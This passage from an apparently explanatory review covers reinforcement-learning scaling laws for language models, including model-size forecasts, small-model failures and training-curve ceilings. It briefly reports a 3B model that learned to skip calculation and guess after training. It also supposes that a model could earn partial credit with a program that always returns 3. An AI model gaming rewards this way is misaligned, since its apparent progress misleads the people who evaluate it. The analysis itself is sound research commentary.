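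The table below shows the values calculated with the same constants for all seven model sizes, next to the accuracy that Tan and colleagues report for the trained models on the held-out problems.

| Size | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | Slope k(N), base | Fall in error per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.0% | 7.8% | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| 1.5B | 11.6% | 13.8% | 0.012 | 2.7% |
| 3B | 18.2% | 21.6% | 0.022 | 5.0% |
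| 7B | 33.8% | 38.0% | 0.044 | 9.6% |
| 14B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 0.068 | 14.5% |
| 32B | 54.0% | 59.0% | 0.098 | 20.3% |
| 72B | 60.7% | 61.7% | 0.122 | 24.6% |

### Predicting the 72B model

The slope in the last row is a forecast from a fit that excluded the 72B model. Tan and colleagues report that the forecast matched the 72B model's actual learning efficiency. The paper gives no formula for E(N), so the fit to the smaller models predicts how quickly the 72B model improves but not the error at which it starts.

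The second kind of forecast predicts the rest of a run from its early part. Its separately fitted constants provide a check on the first set. For base models, they give a 72B slope of 0.114, close to the 0.122 in the table. For instruct models, both sets give 0.103.

The fitted constants agree less well. One instruct fit gives an N₀ of 28.3 billion and a Kmax of 0.144, while the other gives 17.3 billion and 0.128. A higher ceiling (Kmax) with a later halfway point (N₀) produces nearly the same slopes over the measured range. So the slope at 72B looks reliable, but Kmax is too uncertain to treat as a real limit on larger models.

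The levelling-off is also partly an assumption, because the formula flattens for large N whatever the data. Only two of the seven models are larger than 17.4 billion parameters. The fitted slope rises by 85% from 1.5B to 3B and by 24% from 32B to 72B. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the trend beyond 72B, the largest Qwen2.5 model. An alternative formula in their appendix also shows a levelling-off. Under that formula, the maximum reduction in error rate from training rises from 7 percentage points at 3B to 33 at 32B, then falls slightly to 31 at 72B. But the 72B model starts with less error to remove, which would cause some flattening anyway.

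All the fits have an R² above 0.99, so they account for over 99% of the variation in the data. If that figure pools all the model sizes, a high R² is easier to reach, because most of the variation in error is between sizes and the fit can set E(N) freely for each one.

### Would models under 2B have been enough?

Forecasting from models of 0.5B to 32B parameters to one of 72B means extrapolating to little more than twice the largest size. A group that can only afford small models would want to forecast from 1.5B to 72B, a factor of 48, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

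The first version of the paper stopped at 14B and listed a separately fitted slope for most sizes. For the instruct models, the slope was 0.0055 at 0.5B and 0.0063 at 1.5B. Putting those two values into the formula gives an N₀ of about 0.1 billion and a Kmax of about 0.007. With these values, the predicted fall in the 72B model's error is about 1.5% for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 21% from the fit that used models up to 32B.

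The formula has no solution for the base models. Their slope rose from 0.0075 at 0.5B to 0.0338 at 1.5B, a factor of 4.5, but the formula allows at most a factor of 3 when the size triples. The slope then fell to 0.0168 at 3B, half that of the 1.5B model.

Noise is the main reason for this failure. If the slope's true ceiling is 0.152 and N₀ is 17.4 billion, a 1.5B model is so far below N₀ that its slope is almost proportional to its size. The bend that would reveal the ceiling changes the model's error by only about 0.2 percentage points over a tenfold increase in computation, while the standard deviation between repeated 1.5B runs was 0.9 points. A researcher who missed the bend and extended the proportional line to 72B would forecast a 77% fall in error per tenfold increase in computation instead of 25%.

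Middle-sized models give better forecasts. The same two-point calculation with 3B and 14B predicts a fall of 17% for the 72B instruct model, against 21% from the full fit, and 38% for the 72B base model, against 25%. These forecasts are at least the right order of magnitude. Two-point calculations are crude, and the first version's slopes may not be strictly comparable with the later constants, but the small models' results did not show how quickly the large ones would learn.

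### Equal data and equal compute

When every model trains on the same number of problems, the larger model always has the lower error, up to 72B. Comparing models at equal computation puts the larger one at a disadvantage, because a 72B model trains on fewer than half as many problems as a 32B model when their answers are of similar length.

In the first version of the paper, which tested models up to 14B, the larger model also did better with equal computation. Tan and colleagues concluded that training a larger model for fewer steps is better than training a smaller one for longer, though they suspected that this would not hold indefinitely. Results from the 32B and 72B models, added later, confirmed their suspicion. The 32B model did better at low compute budgets, and the 72B overtook it only as the budget grew.

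The formula shows why this happens at the top of the range. With equal computation, the 32B model trains on 2.25 times as many problems as the 72B model, which lowers its error by about 8%, given its own slope. The 72B model therefore needs about 8% lower error on the same problems to match it. Between 7B and 14B, the smaller model learns so slowly that its extra problems lower its error by only about 3%, while the larger model's mean error is 15% lower.

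This comparison counts only the computation for reinforcement learning. The models had already been pretrained, which takes far more computation for a 72B model than for a 1.5B one. Tan and colleagues suggest that this difference is why they did not see the trade-off between model size and training length that is familiar from pretraining.

### The check on Llama 3

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 instruct models with 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B parameters. The same form of equation fitted the results, again with R² above 0.99, and they conclude that the law does not depend on the architecture.

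The constants changed a lot, however, with Kmax between 0.074 and 0.091 for Llama, compared with 0.128 to 0.148 for the Qwen instruct models. By the lower Llama estimate, ten times the computation cuts the 70B model's error by 14%, whereas 21% would have been the prediction from the matching Qwen constants. The 70B Llama's mean accuracy on the held-out problems was 45%, against 57% for the 72B Qwen instruct model. Its runs also varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points instead of 1.4.

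Larger models learn faster in both families, but a forecast made with one family's constants would be quite inaccurate for the other. The Llama evidence is also more limited because it includes no models between 8B and 70B, the range where the curve should bend.

Neither family includes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-R1, have this design. One of Alibaba's later Qwen3 models has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, and it isn't obvious which number should be N in the formula.

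### Size, or something that comes with it

The seven Qwen models differ both in size and in what they had learned before the experiment began. The formula makes learning efficiency depend only on size, though there is good evidence that prior learning also matters.

The JustRL run cut its 1.5B model's average error from 62% to 45%. At the slope Tan and colleagues' formula gives for a 1.5B model, that reduction would take nearly twelve successive tenfold increases in computation. The tests were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. JustRL started from a distilled model and let it write answers almost four times as long. The flat curve therefore applies to an ordinary Qwen2.5 model under Tan and colleagues' conditions and should not be expected of every 1.5B model.

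Tan and colleagues' comparison with other models suggests the same. Qwen3-1.7B, which they had not trained, solved 28.8% of their 500 held-out problems, while their trained 1.5B models solved 11.6% and 13.8%. The Qwen3 scores call for some caution, since they don't rise steadily with size. The 4B model scored 41.8% and the 8B model 36.6%. Perhaps the test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, lowered some of these models' scores, which would if anything make the 1.7B model's lead more striking.

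Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* so that they could separate the effect of model size from the effect of pretraining. They used chess, which small models can play well enough for the results to be informative. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles with a single correct line of play. For four of the sizes, they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining.

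Models pretrained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. The gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. When Shen and colleagues put both model size and tokens into one equation, both had positive effects, but tokens had the larger coefficient.

They then pretrained one 1B language model on mathematical text, saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and trained each checkpoint on mathematics problems. The later checkpoints again improved faster. All 14 have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the differences, and k cannot depend on N alone.

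Size may still contribute to the pattern Tan and colleagues found, because more pretraining would account for it only if the larger Qwen models had also seen more text. The chess result comes from small models with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and nobody has repeated it at 32B. Still, it means that a research group could get more informative results from a 1B model by choosing one with a long pretraining.

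Using the same settings at every size makes the comparison clean, but a learning rate or batch size that suits a 32B model may limit the performance of a 0.5B model. Tan and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem, from 4 to 32, but only at 7B. More answers always gave a lower error for the same number of problems, while the best number of answers for a given amount of computation grew with the computation budget. The best number could well depend on model size too.

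Hard problems may also slow the smaller models' learning, because more of their groups will contain only wrong answers, which gives them nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight answers in a group wrong 66% of the time, while one that solves it half the time will almost never do so. The smallest models solved under 8% of the held-out problems even after training, and they might have improved faster on an easier set.

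### Does the straight line last?

Tan and colleagues tested how far their lines extend on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used other tests in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total computation.

One curve was a straight line in accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Over a short range, this is close to Tan and colleagues' law, in which the logarithm of the error, rather than accuracy, follows a straight line. The other curve was S-shaped and eventually flattens, and is the one Khatri and colleagues use for single runs.

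How well the straight line predicted the model's scores depended on the training data. With 48,000 mathematics problems, the scores stayed close to the line. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems, the scores began to level off and the line increasingly overestimated them, including on MATH-500 and AIME. Forecasts for mathematics tests were more reliable than those for programming and planning.

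Up to step 200, both curves had fit the data with an average R² above 0.99 and were often almost indistinguishable. A near-perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that a line will continue, and the same caution applies to Tan and colleagues' high R² values. Cheng and colleagues used only one model size for these forecasts, so they tested whether a run's own line continues, but not how k relates to model size.

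In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied scaling outside language models by training networks from scratch to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they searched for good settings at each compute budget, trying 7 learning rates and 7 batch sizes with 4 network sizes. The best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in Starpilot and 1.8 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computation.

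At ten times the computation used for fitting, their predicted settings scored nearly as well as the best settings they found, with 32.0 against 32.3 in Starpilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax. They also used the fitted laws to plan a run with about a hundred times the computation, which set a new record in Craftax.

But in Craftax the best network size did not grow steadily with the budget, so Zheng and colleagues left the smallest budget out of their fit to the settings. A researcher with only the two smallest budgets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which size to use. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every reinforcement-learning environment. Game-playing networks have no pretraining, so the numbers can't transfer to language models, but the warning about very small experiments is consistent with the 0.5B and 1.5B slopes.

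*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) also treats the equations of Tan and colleagues and of Khatri and colleagues as "a reading device rather than a universal law". Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, attributes part of the difficulty to what the laws predict. Reinforcement-learning laws predict accuracy on a particular set of problems, which can change a lot with the subject and difficulty, whereas pretraining laws predict how well a model guesses the next token across a huge and varied sample of text. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted constants are hard to interpret outside their test, because error falls at different rates on GSM8K and AIME.

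### Repeated problems and other subjects

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a model needs 50,000 different problems. They trained on smaller subsets with the same mix of difficulty, repeating each subset to keep the total number of training samples fixed. Repeating the data up to 25 times barely changed the final error. Beyond that the results got somewhat worse, and at 100 repetitions the model was clearly overfitting, having adapted so closely to the old problems that it did worse on new ones. With a total of 50,000 samples, 25 repetitions would mean 2,000 distinct problems, and 100 would mean 500.

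This is encouraging for groups with little data, but the evidence comes only from 7B models. A 1.5B model can solve fewer of the problems, so a subset of 2,000 would give it fewer to learn from. It is unknown whether it could tolerate as much repetition. A 72B model might run out of useful problems in a small set sooner, because it would soon solve most of them every time.

The gains carried over to other mathematics tests. Errors on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME24 fell modestly but consistently for most models, and more clearly for the larger ones. Outside mathematics, scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and on 200 science questions from SuperGPQA stayed almost flat throughout training at every model size.

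The exception was a set of 200 zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. The largest models got worse at these as training went on, most clearly the 14B models. Tan and colleagues suspect that intensive training on mathematics interfered with the skills the puzzles need. With 200 puzzles, the sampling error of a score can reach 3.5 points, so small changes mean little, but the decline appeared in both the base and instruct versions.

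The harm may also depend on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' performance changed in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. The logic puzzles are more worrying for small-model research, because a team that trained only the 0.5B and 1.5B models would have found no clear damage to other skills and could have reported, correctly for those sizes, that training on mathematics was harmless.

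## Tasks on which small models gain nothing

Reinforcement learning sometimes doesn't improve a small model on a task where it improves a larger model from the same family a lot. This is partly because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. But some models under 1B parameters do improve, so size alone can't explain the difference.

### How often a group gives a signal

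Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p and samples G independent answers. The answers are all right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The group therefore contains both kinds, and gives GRPO something to learn from, with probability

$$s = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

In a group of 16 answers, the chance s of getting both correct and incorrect ones is about 1.6% when the solve rate p is 0.001, 15% when it is 0.01 and 56% when it is 0.05. The model has to generate about 1,000 answers on average to get one such group at p = 0.001, but only about 29 at p = 0.05. Yet the difference between models with these two solve rates would seem modest on a 100-question test, where they would score about 0% and 5%.

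Training widens the gap, because each success makes the next one likelier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every useful group raises p by a tenth of its current value. A model that starts at p = 0.01 then needs about 60 groups on the same problem to reach p = 0.05, while one that starts at p = 0.001 needs about 700. If the run stops after 100, the first model has clearly learned and the second has hardly changed. Starting skill may rise gradually with size, but the results will look as if there were a minimum size for learning. (This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' smooth scaling law, since averaging over many problems of different difficulty can hide such thresholds.)

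A model's average score alone is not enough to calculate s. A model that solves each problem in 5% of its attempts gets a signal from 56% of its groups. A model that always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average score but gets no signal.

### Causal questions at 3B, 7B and 32B

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on probability questions. Each question describes ten binary variables and which ones influence which, and gives all the probabilities needed for the answer. An association question asks how likely each value of one variable is, given an observed value of another. An intervention question asks the same after someone sets another variable to a chosen value. A counterfactual question asks how likely each value would have been if someone had set another variable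 differently, given what they actually observed.

For each kind of question, the researchers trained the models on 8,000 examples, using GRPO with 32 answers per question. For comparison, they fine-tuned models to state the correct probabilities without reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent on new questions of the same kind. The starting scores are for models prompted to reason.

| Question and model size | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
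|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, 3B | 16.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| Intervention, 7B | 51.0 | 90.4 | 58.2 |
| Intervention, 32B | 89.4 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| Association, 3B | 7.2 | 26.3 | 36.0 |
| Association, 7B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| Association, 32B | 58.7 | 78.0 | 48.0 |
| Counterfactual, 3B | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 7.3 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Counterfactual, 32B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 18.1 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by 17 to 32 points on the first two kinds of question at 7B and 32B, but did worse on all three kinds at 3B. A team that tested only the 3B model would have chosen the wrong method for the larger ones.

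The 3B model's accuracy on intervention questions rose from 16.5% to 50.0%, but nearly all of the gain came from the simplest questions, which involve at most two relevant variables. Accuracy on those rose from 24% to 90%, and the answer is often a number that the model can copy from the question. With three or four relevant variables, accuracy went from 10% to 9%, and with five or more, it went from 4% to 5%. After training, the model had largely stopped calculating, and the share of sampled intervention answers in which it made no attempt to sum over other variables had risen from 36% to 80%.

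A shortage of mixed groups doesn't obviously explain this. With 32 answers, even a question that the model solves 4% of the time produces a mixed group 73% of the time. The 7B model improved from 11% to 41% on association questions of medium complexity, having started at about the same accuracy as the 3B model on intervention questions of medium complexity. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that how a model gets its correct answers matters as well as how often it gets them. Lu and colleagues point out that the 3B model's calculations rarely succeeded, which may be why training pushed it towards guessing.

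Models of all three sizes failed on counterfactual questions. In the answers the researchers read, no model attempted the standard construction for such questions, and explaining it in the prompt did not help. A task can be too hard for a 32B model, just as an easier one can be too hard for a 3B model.

The comparison with supervised training is a little unfair, because only the reinforcement-learning models reasoned before answering. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on its own correct reasoning, it scored 75.8% on intervention questions, about halfway between the scores of the two original methods. On association questions it scored 40.4%, no better than the version trained on answers alone.

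### A programming language with little training data

Banks use the programming language Q to analyse financial data, but there is little Q code on the internet. Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect adapted five Qwen2.5 models to Q (*Technical Report*, 2025). They built 678 programming exercises and kept 136 for testing. Before training, the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models solved none of the test problems, even with four attempts each. On a single attempt, the 14B model solved 0.7% and the 32B model solved 6.6%.

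The team therefore trained each model first on Q code and documentation, then on worked solutions, and finally with GRPO. The GRPO stage improved every model except the smallest, the 1.5B model, whose pass rates typically fell. The 14B and 32B models gained the most.

The set-up put a weak model at a disadvantage. The team sampled only four answers per problem, so a problem with a 5% solve rate produced a mix of right and wrong answers 19% of the time. With 16 answers, it would have done so 56% of the time. The team also compared reward schemes and sampling temperatures mainly at 14B and 32B, and the 1.5B model might have done better with settings chosen for it. Results from a single recipe don't justify the report's conclusion that real progress needs at least 14B parameters.

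Missing signals also can't explain why the 1.5B model got worse, because a group of attempts with identical rewards produces no update. Some updates must have made the model worse. One possible cause is partial credit, since some reward schemes gave credit for each test case that a program passed. In one of the report's example exercises, a program that always returns 3 passes two of the five tests. A model that can't write a correct program could still learn to write that one, though the team does not report whether this happened.

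The 1.5B model's score is also unclear. The abstract of the *Technical Report* places it above GPT-4.1, which solved 2.9% of the problems, but the final comparison with Claude Opus 4 implies that the 1.5B model solved about 0.3%.

### Models under 1B that did improve

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 140M, 360M and 950M parameters that Meta pretrained on text chosen to build reasoning skills. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the 950M base model solved 61.6% of GSM8K, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Even the 140M model reached 16.3%. If all the problems were equally hard, a group of eight answers would include both right and wrong ones, giving reinforcement learning a signal, 98% of the time for the 950M model and 43% of the time for the slightly larger Llama. Meta included the GSM8K training problems in the late stages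 of pretraining, so part of the 950M model's lead may come from familiarity with the format.

The researchers taught the 950M base model the answer format in 100 steps, then ran GRPO for another 100, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each. Its accuracy rose steadily during training and ended at 57.0% on GSM8K, below the 61.6% that the base model had scored with worked examples. The two scores may come from different test conditions, but some of the improvement could be the model learning to solve problems without examples that it could already solve with them.

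Fine-tuning on larger models' solutions worked better than GRPO. The paper reports 74.0% on GSM8K for the fine-tuned version, but its main results table lists 67.5% and puts 74.0% under MATH-500. One of the GSM8K figures is probably a mistake, though either is higher than the GRPO result. The supervised training also used far more data, with four passes through 6.2 million examples compared with 3,200 groups in the GRPO run. Adding GRPO after the supervised training brought no significant improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to improve on the solutions they have imitated. But 100 steps of GRPO is a short run, and JustRL's distilled 1.5B model improved for more than 4,000.

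The ranking was reversed for an even smaller model. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Study into 0.5B Reasoning Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the roughly 7,000 GSM8K training problems. The model scored 45.5% on GSM8K before training and 54.0% after GRPO with 16 answers per problem. It scored only 30.9% after supervised training on the same problems, and 42.3% after training on another model's solutions. On MATH-500, GRPO raised the score only from 31.4% to 32.4%, a difference of five problems.

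The most likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of supervised data. Alibaba had already tuned the 0.5B model extensively, and training it for four passes on a few thousand solutions may have harmed its performance more than it helped. Meta started from a base model and used millions of solutions. Neither study shows that one method is always better for models of this size.

The 0.5B model's gain looks real, since Zhao and colleagues measured a similar starting score, 48.1%. The result for the undistilled base version is less convincing. GRPO brought its score to 34.2%, but the Meta team got 41.8% from the same model without GRPO by giving it eight worked examples.

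### Easier problems, filtering and a supervised start

Sampling more answers per problem is the most direct remedy for missing signals, but it takes a lot of compute. At p = 0.001, a model would need about 820 answers per problem to have the same 56% chance of at least one correct answer that 16 answers give at p = 0.05. Training on problems that the model sometimes solves takes much less compute, but it helps with harder problems only if what the model learns carries over to them.

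In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer-generated problems about counting, graphs and spatial positions. They ran ten models on every problem and called a problem easy if at least two thirds of the models solved it and hard if at most a third did. They then trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or split evenly between easy, medium and hard. Training on easy problems also improved performance on harder ones. Mixed sets worked better still and were up to five times as sample-efficient, so 100 mixed problems could match 500 easy ones.

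This is encouraging for groups with little data, but the model had 4B parameters and already had strong reasoning skills. A 1.5B model might get almost no training signal from the hard third of a mixed set, and the easy set could give better results. Bauer and colleagues also warn that their easy and hard problems differ in several ways, such as graph size and the operation required, so something other than difficulty may explain why the mixed sets worked better.

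Filtering out problems that are too easy or too hard reduces the number of updates needed, but it can't create correct answers that the model never produces. Lu and colleagues kept only questions on which between 9% and 91% of the 32 answers were right. At 7B and 32B, overall accuracy stayed within two points of plain GRPO on all three kinds of question. At 3B, filtering raised accuracy on association questions from 26% to 33%, but the whole gain came from the simplest ones, and the model still failed on the more complex ones. The filtered runs had about a third as many steps because each step took roughly three times as long, so filtering didn't save much computing time.

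The order of the problems can also matter. The Q team's 7B model solved 30% of the test problems after supervised training in order of difficulty, compared with 46% in its best run without the ordering. Each difficulty level lasted only 100 steps, so the ordered run may have been too short.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning can produce correct answers where a model had none, which filtering can't do. That best 7B run began with a model that had solved nothing. But the same kind of preparation was not enough for the 1.5B Q model, and it did harm at 0.5B. When Zhuang and colleagues ran GRPO on the instruct model after supervised training, its score only returned to the original 45.5%. After full training on another model's solutions, the GRPO run collapsed. They conclude that combinations of methods often do better than single ones, but in their results GRPO alone had the highest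 GSM8K score for both starting models.

### Reading a null result at 1.5B

A null result is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups of sampled answers contained both right and wrong ones. If very few did, the experiment mostly measured the model's starting skill, and the same method may work well on a 14B model or on easier problems. Researchers can check this before training by sampling 16 answers to each problem and counting the mixed groups.

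If mixed groups were common and the model still didn't improve, the result is better evidence that the method doesn't work for that model, but it is still little evidence about larger models. The 3B causal model had a fair number of successes to learn from and learned to skip the calculation, while the 7B model learned to calculate better. Reading a sample of answers from before and after training would show this difference.

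A failure at 1.5B also doesn't mean that a larger model is all the task needs, as the counterfactual questions show. If two training methods tie at 1.5B because neither got a training signal, that isn't evidence that they will tie at 32B.

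## Training methods that change rank in longer runs

Two training methods can change rank when the same model is trained for longer. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods by the score each would eventually reach and how fast it got there. Researchers running a small study usually see only the early part of a run, so they may pick a method that learns quickly and then stops improving.

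### A curve with a ceiling

Most of the experiments trained an 8B model on Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems at random. After every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these 16 times, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its average pass rate:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

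R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited training. Cmid and B describe how fast the model approaches that ceiling. Cmid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, methods X and Y both start at R₀ = 0.30 with B = 1.5. Method X has a ceiling of 0.52 and a Cmid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 0.61 and a Cmid of 3,000 GPU-hours.

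| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 4,400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

At 100 GPU-hours, X and Y differ by half a point, which is too little for most tests to detect. At 1,000 hours, X leads by six points, so a team that stopped there would choose it. Y catches up at about 4,400 hours and leads by seven points at 16,000.

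Fitting the curve to a short run doesn't solve the problem, because a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel out. When C is much smaller than Cmid, the formula is close to R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/Cmid)^B. With B = 1.5, a method with twice the total gain of another and a Cmid 59% higher would have almost the same early scores. Most of Shen and colleagues' runs with chess models ended long before the curve flattened, so they fitted straight lines instead, and only the 20M model had enough data to determine a ceiling.

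### What raised the ceiling and what changed the speed

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one part at a time, at first in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two alternatives to DAPO's loss function, CISPO and GSPO, had much higher ceilings. The loss function determines how much each token counts in an update. In this set-up, an older copy of the model writes the answers, so the loss uses each token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy. With DAPO's loss, the model stops learning from a token once this ratio moves too far. CISPO caps the ratio but lets the model keep learning from the token, and GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer.

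Separate programs generate the answers and train the model, and small numerical differences between them distort the ratios. Using 32-bit numbers for the model's final layer in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Several other popular choices mainly changed how fast the model improved. These included how to average the loss over tokens and answers, and whether to drop problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, worked about as well as skipping that step, as Dr. GRPO does, so the different weights the two methods give hard problems mattered little for this 8B model.

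The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is not sharp. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all these runs had the same ceiling to within 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeats of ScaleRL. Even going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision hardly changed the ceiling, though DAPO's loss was still slower, with a B of 1.77 against 2.01 for CISPO.

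So the nine-point gain from higher precision applies to the original recipe and may not appear with another one. Instability could explain part of the gain. The original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were hitting the length limit. It lasted about 6,000 GPU-hours with higher precision and about 7,000 with CISPO. Scores may flatten early in a run that is about to break down, which would lower the ceiling of the fitted curve. The team also had only about 15 scores to fit for the shortest runs, because it tested the model every 100 steps and left out the early scores.

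### Larger batches and longer answers

Larger batches and longer answers both raised the ceiling of the full recipe but slowed early progress. The table lists the constants that Khatri and colleagues fitted. The standard recipe uses 768 answers per batch and allows up to about 14,000 tokens per answer.

| Run | A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8B | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
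| 512 answers per batch | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 answers per batch | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| About 32,000 tokens per answer | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Mathematics and code, mathematics score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30, these constants put the standard batch ahead by 0.60 to 0.53 at 16,000 GPU-hours, and the larger batch catches up only at about 38,000. For starting rates between 0.20 and 0.40, the curves cross between 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Even a comparison at 16,000 GPU-hours, far beyond most academic budgets, would therefore have favoured the standard batch, which has the lower ceiling.

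The larger batch's slow start may partly come from its learning rate, the number that scales each update. Khatri and colleagues list one learning rate and don't describe adjusting it for batch size. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's 30B mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score. When they raised the rate with the square root of the batch size, batches of 512 to 8,192 answers gave nearly the same scores after the same total number of answers. A better learning rate can therefore remove the slow start, but their comparison covers only on the order of 160,000 answers, while Khatri and colleagues' longest run used about 15 million, so it can't establish whether the ceilings would also match.

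In smaller models, the best number of answers per problem changed as runs got longer. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4B to 8B parameters in *IsoCompute Playbook*. With a fixed number of problems per batch, runs with few answers per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more answers overtook them later. On the easier problems, 512 answers per problem eventually did best, and using up to 2,048 brought no further gain. Khatri and colleagues found little effect when they varied the number from 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed. The two results are compatible because the total batch grew with the number of answers in the *IsoCompute Playbook* runs.

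The best number also depended on the model and the problems, so 512 may not be best for other models or problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also tested two common additions to the loss, one that rewards varied word choice and one that penalises drift from the starting model. Together they gave the best results on problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 30% to 60% of the time. On problems that it solved at most 6% of the time, they made training unstable, and the model did better without them. A problem that a 7B model solves half the time may be nearly impossible for a 1.5B model, so the same additions could help the larger model and harm the smaller one on identical data.

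Batch size can change whether GRPO or the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) performs better. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares them on control tasks, mathematics and long computer tasks. GRPO led from a batch size of 4 in some settings and only from about 4,000 in others. In still others, PPO led even at the largest batch size tested.

### Predicting the 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch. They fitted the curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and later scores stayed close to its forecast. This fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and refitting to the whole run raised it only to 0.655. They also fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the first half of the run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem.

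The forecast was accurate, but most of the learning had happened before it began. With the constants in the table, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. If the model started at 0.30, the second half of the run added less than two points. The 16,000-hour runs are a somewhat harder test, since the standard recipe had made 90% of its gain by 8,000 hours, when the forecast began. In all of these runs, the curve had begun to flatten before the forecast started, and a group with a small budget would need to forecast much earlier.

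In the Qwen3-14B runs of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the S-shape was a better guide than the straight line only when the training data included code. They also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both shapes are close approximations over a limited range of compute, so you can't tell from a short run which one it will follow.

Khatri and colleagues measured the curve on 1,000 problems held back from the training collection, but results on other tests can differ. In runs with smaller batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems were still rising.

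### From one model size to another

The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. It supports a forecast from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours on the same 8B model, but it has no term for the number of parameters, so a curve fitted to a 1.5B model gives no ceiling for an 8B one. (Tan and colleagues' power law does include size, but it compares models under a single method.)

The constants changed considerably for the larger model in the study, Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 sub-networks that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. Khatri and colleagues fitted its curve on data up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast held up to 45,000. The curve's ceiling was 0.71, and the model passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. ScaleRL therefore worked predictably on both models, but each forecast needed data from the model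 it was for.

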